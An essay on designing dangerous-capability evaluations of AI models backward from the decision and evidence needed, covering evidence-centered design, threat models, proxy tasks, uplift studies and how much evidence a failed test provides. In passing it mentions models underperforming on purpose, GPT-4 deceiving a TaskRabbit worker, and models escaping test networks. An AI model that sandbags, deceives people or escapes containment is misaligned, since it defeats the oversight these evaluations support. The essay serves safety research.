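# Designing dangerous-capability evaluations backward from the evidence needed, without fully demonstrating the hazard

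## What backward design is, and why some hazards cannot be tested directly

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system could cause severe harm or help a person cause it. AI developers run these tests on their own models, and outside researchers and auditors run them too. In biology, an evaluator might check how many questions about the development of biological weapons a chatbot answers correctly. In computer security, an evaluator might give a model facts about how a system checks its users' identity and see whether the model finds the flaws. Both examples come from *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a report on how developers could argue that a system is safe to release.

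Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate term, alignment evaluation, for testing what a model tends to do when nobody pushes it. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion and self-proliferation (a model getting out of its local environment and running further AI systems on computing power it has bought). The extreme harms it covers are on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if the model's abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself.

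People run dangerous-capability evaluations to inform decisions, so a score that nobody can connect to a decision is of little use, even if it was measured carefully. A worrying result during training can lead a developer to pause the run, change the training method or settle for a smaller model. Before release, the results help the developer decide whether to release the model, which safeguards to put around it and how closely to guard it against theft. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, similarly states that a risk assessment should tell its readers whether a risk has passed the threshold at which somebody must act.

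### The three stages

The phrase "backward design" comes from schoolteaching. *Understanding by Design* (Wiggins and McTighe, 1998) describes planning a course in three stages. The teacher first identifies what students should understand and be able to do by the end, then determines what would be acceptable evidence that they have got there, and only then plans lessons and activities. The order is backward compared with the usual habit. Wiggins and McTighe write that many teachers begin with a textbook, a favourite lesson or a time-honoured activity and think about assessment once the teaching is over. They credit the logic of backward design to the educator Ralph Tyler, who set it out in 1949.

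Their worked example is a fifth-grade teacher, Bob James, who has three weeks to teach nutrition. He would normally give a quiz or two, grade a project and finish with a multiple-choice test. When he asks himself what he wants the children to take away, he decides they should be able to plan a balanced diet for themselves and others, and he notices that his usual assessments barely test this. He admits that he tends "to test what is easy to test". So he asks the class to propose a nutritionally balanced menu for its own three-day trip to an outdoor education centre.

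Evaluators of AI systems are tempted to use existing tests because so many are available. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and found several traditions of testing that had developed with little contact. In benchmarking, the largest and most familiar tradition, researchers give many systems one standard set of items, often multiple-choice, and compare their average scores. This works well for comparing how much biology two models know. It does not settle whether either model could help someone make a weapon, because the items were chosen for another purpose. Burden and colleagues place safety tests in a different tradition, which aims at assurance and tends to look at a model's worst case instead of its average.

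Evaluators of AI systems can follow the same sequence as teachers who use backward design. They first decide what they need to understand, then decide what evidence would be good enough, and use those two answers to choose the tasks. Wiggins and McTighe put the test in the second stage and teaching in the third, but an evaluator has no lessons to plan, so the tasks move to the third stage. AI evaluators also do not appear to use the term "backward design".

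### Evidence-centered design

Evidence-centered design, a method from educational testing, fits more closely because it deals only with tests. Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond developed it in the 1990s at the Educational Testing Service in the United States. *On the structure of educational assessments* (Mislevy, Steinberg and Almond, 2003) laid out the framework, and *A Brief Introduction to Evidence-Centered Design* (Mislevy, Almond and Lukas, 2003) illustrated it with an example modelled on large standardised tests such as the Graduate Record Examinations.

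The method treats a test as an argument. In *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, Mislevy and Riconscente (2005) recommend that test designers write this argument before they write the questions. It has three main parts, which they take from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin: a claim about what a person can do, data on what the person said or did, and a warrant, which is the general reason why data of this kind support a claim of that kind. They use a court case about a stolen red car to show the gap between data and claim. A witness saw the defendant driving a red car soon after the theft, which counts against her, but a friend may have lent her a different red car that day. Good evidence has to address alternative explanations like this one.

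Zieky (2014), in *An introduction to the use of evidence-centered design in test development*, reduces the argument to one sentence, "If (X), then (Y) because (Z)", and illustrates it with a test for firefighters. A candidate must drag a 200-pound dummy 45 feet through a smoke-filled hallway within a time limit. If she succeeds (X), she has shown part of the strength and speed that the job demands (Y), because the task reproduces important physical features of the job under realistic conditions (Z). The test provides this evidence without leaving a real person in a burning house. However, the inference depends on Z. If the dummy weighed 40 pounds, the candidate would still pass and the examiner could time her just as precisely, but the result would be very weak evidence of her fitness for the work.

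The designer then builds three models, which here means detailed specifications. The student model specifies what the test measures, the evidence model specifies how observations count towards that measurement, and the task model specifies what kind of situation will produce those observations. The designer goes back and forth between the three. Zieky notes that a team may try repeatedly to write tasks that yield the evidence it needs and find that it can't within its limits of time or money. If those limits can't be relaxed, the team has to change the claim. For dangerous capabilities, safety is also a limit, and it is harder to relax than most.

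Zieky also gives a way to check whether a claim is clear enough to test. The designer tries to imagine evidence that would settle the claim under ideal conditions. If they can't think of any, the claim is too vague. This check is useful for hazards because an evaluator can imagine the decisive demonstration and use it to make the claim more precise without carrying it out.

The method takes more time at the start than ordinary test writing, and designers must still check scores against outside evidence later. Zieky thinks it helps least when a testing programme is producing new versions of an old exam, and most when designers are measuring something for the first time. Evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities clearly belong to the second group. *ECBD* (2024), short for evidence-centered benchmark design, adapts the approach to tests of language technology. Under its framework, benchmark makers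 describe each design choice, justify it and support the justification with evidence. It covers benchmarks in general, though, and does not specifically address abilities that would be dangerous to observe.

### From a threat model to a proxy task

For dangerous capabilities, Clymer and colleagues describe a sequence of steps that an educational tester would recognise. They start with an outcome that must not happen, such as terrorists developing a biological weapon with an AI system's help. They then ask how it could happen; in their example, a terrorist asks a chatbot for detailed instructions. The outcome and route together form a threat model, which describes who could cause which harm with the system's help, and how. Finally, they choose a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the hazardous one. In this example, it is a set of questions related to developing such weapons, and the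 system passes if it answers more than half of them correctly.

A proxy task must be one that a system has to be able to do in order to carry out the route in the threat model. The reverse need not be true. A chatbot that fails basic questions about a subject will presumably be a poor guide to it, but one that answers them well may still be unable to guide an untrained person through months of practical work.

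Inferring safety from a failed test also needs care, because a system can fail a task that it is able to do. The evaluator may have worded the request badly or left out a tool the system needed, and Clymer and colleagues add that more advanced systems might underperform on purpose. Elicitation means using prompts, tools or further training to get a model's best performance in a test. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had been in use for many months before researchers showed that having it reason step by step significantly improved its performance. For this reason, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends reading a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Beyond prompting, Clymer and colleagues want the people who designed the proxy tasks to do the tasks themselves, record how they did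 them, and train the system on the recordings. If the system still fails, that is stronger evidence that it cannot do the task.

When the threat model involves a human, evaluators may need to measure uplift instead of the model's own score. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the AI system than with the other resources they have. The *Singapore Consensus* explains that researchers measure it by comparing people who have the system with people who do not. A model could give detailed, accurate information about a subject and still provide almost no uplift if the same people could find all of that information in a library.

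### Reasons for stopping short of the full act

Trying to make a weapon with a system's help would be the most convincing test of whether the system can help make one, and backward design is roundabout by comparison. Evaluators have several reasons not to run the direct test, though not every reason applies to every hazard.

The plainest reason some hazards cannot be tested directly is that the test itself would do the harm. A successful attempt to make a biological weapon, for example, would produce a real weapon. Tests that nobody thinks of as dangerous can also cause smaller harms. When the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, examined GPT-4, it used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues mention that case alongside a much worse possibility, that a badly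 run test of self-proliferation could end with a model actually spreading.

Law and ethics also prevent some direct tests. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its member states to develop such weapons, and most countries make it a crime to break into a computer without the owner's permission. Good intentions do not obviously exempt an evaluator from either prohibition. Some tests would be legal but still wrong. It is hard to imagine an ethics board approving a study that tests whether a model can manipulate unwitting people into serious harm by letting it try.

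Testing can also create an information hazard, the risk that knowledge produced or published through a test helps someone do harm. Even the result alone can help. Shevlane and colleagues repeat the observation that in the 1940s, the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb was that it was possible. Test questions carry a similar risk because another group could train its own model on them. The elicitation methods that finally got a model to perform are also a risk.

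A full test may also create the dangerous ability it was meant to detect, if the evaluator trains the model until it shows that ability. Shevlane and colleagues are fairly relaxed about evaluators who apply standard training methods to an existing model, but they worry about work original enough to count as research in its own right. They compare such work to gain-of-function experiments, in which virologists give a virus new properties to study them. The risk of creating the ability conflicts with the advice of Clymer and colleagues to train the system hard before accepting that it has failed. A proxy task eases this conflict because the training builds skill at the proxy instead. Some conflict remains, because training on a proxy closer to the hazard gives better evidence but also builds a more dangerous skill.

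### Hazards that fit inside a simulation

How much of the hazardous act an evaluator must leave out of a test depends on the hazard. Burden and colleagues distinguish testing a system in real operation, such as a self-driving car on public roads, from testing it on designed tasks, such as driving on a closed circuit or in a simulation. Evaluators use designed tasks when real-world testing would be "difficult, unsafe or unethical", and sometimes because an artificial task measures the ability more accurately.

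Computer attacks are well suited to direct testing. An evaluator can build a private network from real software and let the model attempt a complete break-in. The break-in is real but has no victim. However, the practice network may be easier to breach than a defended one, which makes success there weaker evidence of what the model could do against real defences. The model may also get out of the practice network, and in 2026 evaluations of this kind did real damage to outside organisations.

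A biological weapon has no such substitute. Whether a person with a chatbot's help would end up with a working biological agent depends on materials, equipment and manual skill, and current software cannot simulate all of these. The only complete test is to make the agent. Evaluators can test parts of the process or have people work with something harmless, but they will always have to infer the danger from incomplete evidence.

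Persuasion falls somewhere in between. Google DeepMind built a game, Make-me-say, in which a language model must lead an unaware human partner to say a particular word. The model has to manipulate a real person, but the stakes are trivial. More rounds of the game would not show whether a model that is good at it could also talk someone into a serious crime, because that question concerns the warrant, the reasoning that connects the game results to the hazard.

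Simulation avoids harm to victims and most of the legal problems, but it does much less to address the other two reasons for restraint. A model that gets through a simulated company's defences leaves a record of how it did so. If the simulation used real software, the same steps may work against anyone who runs that software.

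## Stating the decision and the claim before choosing any task

An evaluator working backward first settles which decision the result will inform. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) describe four steps to take before designing any test: defining the decision, describing the threat, identifying the critical capability and setting a threshold for it. They worked at Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), which builds evaluations for governments and AI developers. Their advice comes from practice, and they leave experimental validation to future work.

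### From a decision to a threshold

Gekker and colleagues use the example of a decision-maker who must allow or forbid the deployment of an AI system. The worry is that the system might enable software developers with no background in computer security to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.

They begin by asking how the decision-maker will use the results. The evaluation might be the only basis for the decision or one of several inputs. Experts might interpret the scores, or a computer might turn them into a verdict automatically. In the example, experts read the results, and the decision-maker cares only about the coming year and their own jurisdiction. This excludes attacks on other countries' infrastructure and anything that would only become possible in several years.

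The threat model comes next, along with a risk scenario, which is Gekker and colleagues' term for a threat model with particulars such as the type of target and the time frame filled in. They assume that the decision-maker is worried only about insiders, meaning developers who already work for an infrastructure operator, so the threat model excludes outside attackers. It includes all types of infrastructure, but if the state has no nuclear plants, it doesn't need a scenario about one.

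To find the critical capability, the evaluator asks which skills would make a critical difference to this attacker. Such a skill may be a bottleneck, the hardest part of the work, or something that lets the attacker operate on a much larger scale. An insider can already program and knows the employer's systems, so help with programming would add little and researching the target from outside is unnecessary. That leaves lateral movement, which means getting from one computer on a network to more important ones while still being able to run malicious code.

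Finally, the evaluator sets the capability threshold. In the example, the system reaches it if it can write code that moves through the network and causes damage 10% of the time. The evaluator can run the test against the security products that infrastructure operators in the state use now or will install within the year. Code that those products would stop before it did harm does not count.

Gekker and colleagues do not derive the 10% figure, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts an insider gets. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success. However, the first failure might alert the security team and end the attack. The risk scenario should specify how many attempts the insider gets, and whether a failure ends the attack, before anyone argues about the percentage.

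A threshold should be reasonably easy to measure and clearly connected to the threat, and experts should be able to agree on whether a result exceeds it. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, an earlier version of the same advice, adds that it is better for experts to disagree while designing the evaluation than while judging the result. Once the results are in, everyone knows which interpretation would delay the release, and that could influence their judgment.

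Evaluators who choose tasks before stating their claim can end up measuring something unrelated to it. Several teams have tested models' hacking skills with challenges from CSAW, a computer security competition. Gekker and colleagues point out that some of these challenges have little to do with security; one requires a standard search algorithm to find the way through a maze. A model can score points on such puzzles without being more useful to an attacker. An evaluator who had already settled on a claim about lateral movement by an insider would leave them out.

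### Turning a worry into a testable claim

The insider example starts with a worry about what people could do with an AI system but ends with a threshold for the system's own code. To connect the two, the evaluator needs a claim that names the actor, the help the system gives, the outcome, the comparison and the time period.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, calls for part of this. At a minimum, a report should describe the type of actor, the kind of misuse (for example, whether it involves a known or new pathogen) and the AI capabilities that cause concern. The sample threat model describes a small group whose members have at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000 to spend. It assumes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for such a group, so an AI model that gave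 accessible, PhD-level advice on them would be a concern.

For the insider example, "The model could help malicious insiders attack critical infrastructure" would be a bad version of the claim because almost any result would be compatible with it. For instance, explaining what a firewall is would arguably count as help.

A better version would be: "Over the next twelve months, a software developer with no training in computer security who works for an infrastructure operator in this state could use the model to write code that spreads from their own computer to a more important one on the operator's network and damages it. The developer would succeed in at least 10% of attempts, and more often than a similar developer with only a search engine and the AI models already on the market." The evaluator still has to decide how much more often would matter. That decision belongs in the acceptance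 rule, which is written before testing and defines which results count as enough evidence.

Each part of the claim affects the test. If the claim does not specify the actor, the evaluator might recruit security professionals, who could succeed with little help from the model. If the comparison group has only a search engine, the evaluator will credit the new model with help that older chatbots already give. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biological tests for AI agents, includes precisely specified human baselines among its design principles because without them nobody can tell how much a new model adds to what people could already do.

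The comparison also determines which of the three kinds of risk distinguished by Gekker and colleagues the evaluator is measuring. Absolute risk comes directly from the AI system. Marginal risk is the increase over the risk people could pose anyway with other technology and available information. Residual risk is the increase that remains when the system's safeguards are in place and nobody gets around them.

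Suppose that developers with the model succeed in 30% of attempts and developers without it succeed in 28%. The 30% success rate is alarming, but the model accounts for little of it. Measuring marginal risk therefore requires a comparison group without the model. If the released version refuses all such requests, developers who have it should do no better than those who don't, so the residual risk is close to zero for as long as the safeguards hold. An evaluator who wants to measure residual risk should test the model with its safeguards on, and the decision-maker will need separate evidence that attackers cannot get around them.

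The evaluator also has to choose between trying to rule a capability in and ruling it out, because these usually need different tests. A hard, realistic task is best for showing that a model has the capability. An easier task can be enough to show that a model lacks it, as long as anyone who could do the real thing would also pass. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on fixing laboratory problems, which they think is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A model that did worse than science undergraduates on this test would clearly lack the capability of concern, while one that did better would need more testing.

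Many results support neither conclusion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that current tests generally cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. It notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have published evaluations in which they could not rule out harmful biological, cyber or chemical capabilities in their models. Failing to rule out a capability is different from showing that the model has it, so the decision-maker should settle in advance what to do in each case.

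### Justifying the choices that follow

Once the claim is written down, the evaluator should be able to use it to justify every later choice. *ECBD*, which adapts evidence-centered design to language technology, provides a worksheet of 20 questions for this. Before answering most of them, a benchmark's makers specify its intended use: which systems they will test, who will use the results and how those people should interpret them.

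The framework then divides the design into five modules. The capability module defines the abilities that the benchmark measures and connects them to the intended use. The content module covers the pool of available test items. The adaptation module covers how the makers will prepare each model, for instance by showing it worked examples or training it further. The assembly module covers which items they select from the pool and whether those are enough. The evidence module covers how they score each response and combine the scores. The makers must describe, justify and support each choice in all five modules.

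The framework's developers tried it on three existing benchmarks. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions that real users asked, SuperGLUE combines eight existing datasets to test general language understanding, and HELM combined 15 datasets when its paper first appeared. For each benchmark, two or three of the developers filled in the worksheet using the benchmark's original paper, and at least two others checked the answers.

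They found plenty of description but little justification. None of the three papers said much about who should use the results or how, and HELM explicitly left this to the users. SuperGLUE treated causal reasoning as part of language understanding without defining it or explaining the connection. HELM reused BoolQ to measure social bias, among other things, although BoolQ was not designed for that and HELM gave no reason to think it would work. Where the papers justified their scoring methods at all, they often just called them standard or cited earlier work.

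This is a small study, and a missing justification doesn't show that a score is wrong. But without one, readers can't tell whether the score supports the use they have in mind. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) argues that every evaluation depends on a theory of what capability is, and found experimentally that a model's reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's modelling assumptions. When the decision is whether to release a system that might help someone make a weapon, those assumptions need to be written down. *ECBD* also warns that people might treat its questions as a checklist, and the worksheet cannot prevent that.

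### From a threat to a set of questions

Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) worked in a similar order on biological weapons. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, they started from an account of how an attack would unfold and derived the questions from it. So far, the framework covers only bacteria.

Their main complaint about earlier benchmarks is that the questions do not correspond to steps an attacker would have to take. A model might fail three quarters of the questions while its correct answers add up to fairly complete instructions for one step, so its low average would understate the danger. They also argue that earlier benchmarks concentrate on sophisticated threats, although groups with little skill are more likely to attempt an attack and would gain more from a model's help.

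With advice from ten biosecurity experts, the team divided a bacterial attack into nine categories of activity and 27 smaller elements, which covered operational matters, such as avoiding detection, as well as biology. The same experts then identified 117 tasks, marked each one as essential or helpful, and estimated how much an AI model could contribute to it. They looked for tasks that would stay relevant for at least five years, so that the list would not go out of date with every new technology.

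Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. The non-experts imitated untrained attackers. For the task of identifying weapons that suit a group's goals, for example, one question was which weapons of mass destruction terrorist groups have historically favoured.

After review, 1,361 questions remained. The team removed duplicates, nonsensical questions and questions about terrorism in general. They also removed questions that people could easily answer without AI, because correct answers would not show uplift. A team measuring knowledge of biology would have had no reason to remove these easy questions. The team published the categories and elements but restricted the ordered task list to vetted users, because the list could serve as a blueprint for an attack.

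In the third paper of the series, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried the finished set of 1,010 open-ended prompts on an unnamed model. Fifteen experts rated its answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, danger to the public and how likely a user was to accept them. Because every prompt belongs to a task, the evaluators could see which parts of an attack the model helped with most. But the trial did not compare people with and without the model, so its evidence about uplift still depends on how well the team chose the questions and on the experts' judgement.

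### What the decision-maker has to understand

Backward design starts from understanding, and in an evaluation the decision-maker needs that understanding most. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that the decision-maker may lack it. Developers increasingly present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under time pressure, and with AI tools writing some of the documents, a developer can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody involved really understands.

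Barrett and colleagues want the decision-maker to show that they can reason through the argument, explain it in their own words, predict how it would hold up under changed conditions, challenge it, and revise it. In the insider example, the decision-maker should be able to say what would happen to the conclusion if the operators replaced their security products, and to suggest why the test might be misleading, perhaps because the practice network was easier to attack than a real one.

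They apply these abilities to the safety case, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and how somebody has framed it. The framing matters because a person could understand everything else and still answer the wrong question. For example, someone choosing between releasing a model and withholding it might never have considered releasing it only to vetted users.

No decision-maker can master every technical detail, so Barrett and colleagues let them rely on an expert for parts of the argument if they can explain why the expert deserves trust. The decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and notes whether the decision depends on each item. For example, they may not need to know how a test's software works, but learning whether the test included a comparison group could easily change the decision.

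The proposal is still at an early stage. Barrett and colleagues worked through two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company, and showed they could devise tests for all five abilities. They have not yet given those tests to any decision-maker.

### Working backward from a gold-standard test

*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), an earlier piece by *STREAM* co-author Luca Righetti, proposes starting from the most convincing test imaginable. It describes a hypothetical AI company whose model does well on a test of biological knowledge. Sceptics reply that recalling facts is not the same as making a weapon, so the company tests whether the model can fix failed laboratory procedures, and then whether it can guide a beginner through real laboratory work. Even if the model passes, sceptics can say that the virus in the test was too easy to make, that terrorists don't have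 professional laboratories, or that obtaining materials and planning an attack are separate obstacles.

He concludes that a model that fails these tests is probably safe, but one that passes them may or may not be dangerous. Developers respond to each pass by writing a somewhat harder test. If progress is fast, models could pass every available test while decision-makers still consider the evidence too weak to justify a costly step such as pausing development.

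Righetti's hypothetical gold standard is a large randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have AI mentors and half only the internet. Each participant would get $50,000, about three months and a secure laboratory equipped like a garage lab, and would have to find a procedure, buy equipment and learn the practical skills alone. Anyone who succeeded would win a large prize. Righetti thinks experts might agree that an AI model poses massive risks if it passes a test like this.

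He accepts that the full trial may be too impractical or unethical to run. Evaluators could have an expert supervise, use a virus they know is defective, and give the most dangerous steps to a trusted team working with law enforcement. Starting from the full trial lets evaluators see how each concession weakens the evidence. If the participants make a harmless virus, for instance, evaluators have to argue separately that the result carries over to a dangerous one that takes more skill.

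Righetti leaves important details open, including who counts as a non-expert and whether a 5% success rate would justify drastic action. A commenter on his repost of the essay to the forum LessWrong, *dangerous capability tests should be harder*, asked what would follow if both groups had high success rates. Another commenter replied that this would be bad news, but that safeguards on AI models would probably not be the way to reduce the risk. In Gekker and colleagues' terms, the absolute risk would be high and the marginal risk low.

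Another commenter preferred several levels of test, each corresponding to a higher level of danger. This seems a sensible addition, because a single very demanding test gives no warning until a model passes it, and a three-month trial may finish after the developer wants to release the model. Evaluators could use the gold standard to define what they need to know and easier tests to find out when a model is getting close to meeting it.

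### Threats that nobody has listed

One objection to this planning is that it could miss threats evaluators did not foresee, because every task comes from a claim and every claim comes from a threat model. Ackerman and colleagues admit that, as far as they know, nobody who develops biothreat benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack. Developers have to rely on past cases and deduction, and a real attacker may be more motivated than they are to find an unusual route. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use.

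Part of the answer is to revise threat models repeatedly. Gekker and colleagues think defining every threat in advance is often unfeasible, so they recommend starting with the main ones and refining them as the evaluations develop. Ackerman and colleagues organised their framework so that if a new technology changes one step of an attack, evaluators can replace only that step's tasks and questions. *ABC-Bench* recommends basing threat models on both past attempts at bioterrorism and what new technology might make possible.

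Developers can also keep a list of dangers they do not yet know how to test for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an OpenAI policy under which the company maintains a threat model for each capability category it tracks. The company keeps separate research categories for capabilities that need more research and threat modelling before it can measure them.

Revision only helps if someone notices the new threat, so evaluators also need open-ended probing. In red teaming, people act as adversaries and look for harmful uses without a fixed list of questions. Ackerman and colleagues cite advice to combine open benchmarks, which are cheap to run, with more in-depth red teaming. Testers can still miss threats, but they are free to follow up on surprises. When they find one, the evaluator should write a new claim and run a new test. Rewriting the old claim to fit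 the surprise would make the result look like a successful prediction when it was not.

The decision-maker also needs a record of what the planning left out. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether a safety case holds only because someone narrowed the boundary of the system. In the insider example, a reassuring result would apply only to employees without security training over one year in one state. It would not show whether the same model could help an experienced attacker break in from outside.

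## Deciding in advance what evidence will be enough

Once an evaluator has a claim, they can write its acceptance rule. The rule must specify what kind of evidence to collect and how strong a result has to be before the decision-maker acts on it.

### Four tiers of evidence on biological risk

*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, a 2026 essay from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, sorts evidence on whether AI increases biological risk into four tiers. From weakest to strongest, these are theoretical arguments, evaluations, real-world uplift studies and actual incidents.

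A theoretical argument might start from the obstacles that defeated past attempts to make biological weapons, or from how useful AI has become in another field, such as programming. Such arguments take few resources to produce, and SecureBio credits them with bringing many people into the field and justifying later spending on better evidence. But they rarely convince anyone who doubts that a model's ability in one field carries over to another, and they are a weak basis for a costly decision.

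SecureBio uses "evaluation" to mean a test of a model's capability that runs entirely on computers. Developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model usually costs a fraction of that. SecureBio compares evaluations to test-tube studies in drug development, which come between reasoning about how a drug should work and testing it in patients.

The scores can be too low if the elicitation was weak or the developer suppressed the model's performance on the test, and too high if the answers leaked into the training data. Even an accurate score may reveal little about how much the model would help with practical laboratory work, and nobody knows at what score a model would suddenly become much more useful to an attacker. Tests also become less informative as models reach the top marks. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs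 actually measure the risk*, question sets that a computer can mark made up about 40% of Anthropic's published biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models were quickly reaching top marks on the publicly described ones.

A large uplift study in a real laboratory costs millions of dollars, so researchers might repeat it every year but not for every new model. If the trial is too short, has too few participants or sets an unsuitable task, it may be unable to detect an effect, and readers may take the null result to mean that there is no risk. Even a good study can be set aside by a decision-maker who worries about people with some training if its participants were novices. So far, SecureBio counts only one study as large enough, a laboratory trial by the organisation Active Site.

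Incidents and near-misses would be the strongest evidence, but nobody wants to obtain it that way. Even they might not be conclusive, because investigators would have to show that the attack would have failed without AI. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who could almost have managed alone, which would make AI's contribution hard to isolate. The investigations of the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States and of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, took years even without that question.

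SecureBio considered adding a tier between theory and evaluations for demonstrations, such as a transcript of a model providing alarming help. It decided against this because a demonstration should draw on good evidence and cannot replace it. A transcript can prove that a model did something once, and it can make a risk vivid to people who wouldn't read a table of scores. But it doesn't show how many other attempts failed, or whether a search engine would have helped as much.

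Evidence from a lower tier may be enough for a model that is far from the capability threshold, because even a large measurement error would not bring it close. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes three methods that demand increasing effort. The developer can first compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model it has already judged safe. If the new model isn't clearly weaker, the developer can test whether it removes a bottleneck, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can simulate a large part of the attack, with and without the model.

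### A worked example

The strength of a result as evidence depends on how often capable and incapable models would produce it. The following example uses invented numbers. An evaluator wants to know whether a model could guide an untrained person in making a dangerous pathogen, and has a proxy task for this. Before the test, experts think there is a 20% chance the model is capable. A capable model would pass the proxy 95% of the time. An incapable one would pass 40% of the time, because the proxy is easier than the real task.

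Of 1,000 models in this position, 200 would be capable, and 190 of those would pass and 10 would fail. Of the 800 incapable models, 320 would pass and 480 would fail. Of the 510 models that pass, 190 are capable, so a pass raises the probability that a model is capable from 20% to about 37%. Of the 490 that fail, 10 are capable, so a failure lowers that probability from 20% to about 2.04%.

Whether 2.04% is low enough depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose that missing a hazard is 50 times as bad as restricting a model unnecessarily. If p is the probability that the model is capable, releasing it has an expected loss of 50p and restricting it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Restriction is better when 50p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/51, about 1.96%. Because 2.04% is above that threshold, the decision-maker should restrict the model even though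 it failed the test.

The test could not have changed the decision, because the probability was above 1.96% before the test and would have stayed above it after either result. The evaluator could have calculated this before running the test.

Suppose the evaluator improves the test so that capable models pass it 98% of the time. Now only 4 of the 200 capable models fail, along with the same 480 incapable ones. A model that fails therefore has about a 0.8% chance of being capable, which is low enough to clear it. Raising the pass rate among capable models by three percentage points, from 95% to 98%, cuts the number that fail by more than half.

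Making the task harder would have had the opposite effect, making a pass stronger evidence that the model has the capability and a failure weaker evidence that it doesn't. If capable models passed a harder version 80% of the time and incapable ones 10%, a pass would raise the probability that the model is capable to about 67%, but a failure would still leave it at about 5%.

These numbers would be hard to estimate in practice. Theoretical arguments and results from earlier models can inform the 20%. The 95% is harder to estimate because measuring it directly would require a collection of models known to be capable of the hazard. SecureBio suggests looking for what it calls correlates of uplift. If one model helps participants in an uplift study avoid a common laboratory mistake and another does not, researchers can check whether a cheap test of the same method also separates the two models.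 If the test does so reliably, they could use it on each new model without repeating the study.

The decision-maker has to judge how bad it is to wrongly clear a dangerous model compared with wrongly suspecting a safe one. SecureBio considers the first error far worse but does not put a number on the difference. Epoch AI's assessment of one real decision is consistent with this reasoning. Epoch was uncertain what benchmark scores implied about biological risk, but judged that Anthropic was largely justified in activating its AI Safety Level 3 precautions, a stricter set of safeguards.

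The conclusion is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. With a prior probability of 19% instead of 20%, or a cost ratio of 45 instead of 50, the original failure would have been enough to clear the model. Nobody can estimate either number that precisely, so an evaluator should prefer a test whose result would lead to the same decision across the plausible range of both.

### When the model never succeeds

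Many tests consist of repeated runs, and a model may fail all of them. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the success rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). At any higher rate, the probability of at least one success would have been above 95%.

The bound is about 26% after 10 failed runs, 5% after 60, and 1% after 300. In the earlier example of a malicious insider, the threshold was a 10% success rate, so the bound would fall below it only after 29 failures in a row. An evaluator who stopped after 10 could not rule out a success rate more than twice the threshold.

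The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Three hundred attempts at the same puzzle give evidence about that puzzle only. If every task in a set requires a fact the model lacks, the model will fail them all, and the evaluator will learn much less than from the same number of independent runs.

The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the test, attempted with the same prompts and tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits how the capability was elicited is really a claim about a testing configuration. Three hundred failures do not show that the chance of the real hazard is below 1%, because the real act may be easier than the proxy task in some respects and harder in others, and attackers can try more than once.

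Running more tests is sometimes an inefficient way to get better evidence. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks how far a test with no harmful outputs should shift someone's beliefs about a model's harm rate, meaning how often it produces harmful output. To favor a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by ten to one, an evaluator needs 458 harmless responses in a row. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, 520 harmless responses provide little evidence, because they are 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence.

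Kaur proposes using a test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones. For example, a skilled attacker might get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by this attacker would be as informative as about 4,400 harmless responses in the harder comparison. But if the attacker would also succeed against 90% of safe models, a failure would not help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur works at the research arm of a security company and the rates are illustrative, but anyone can check the algebra by hand.

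### Safety buffers

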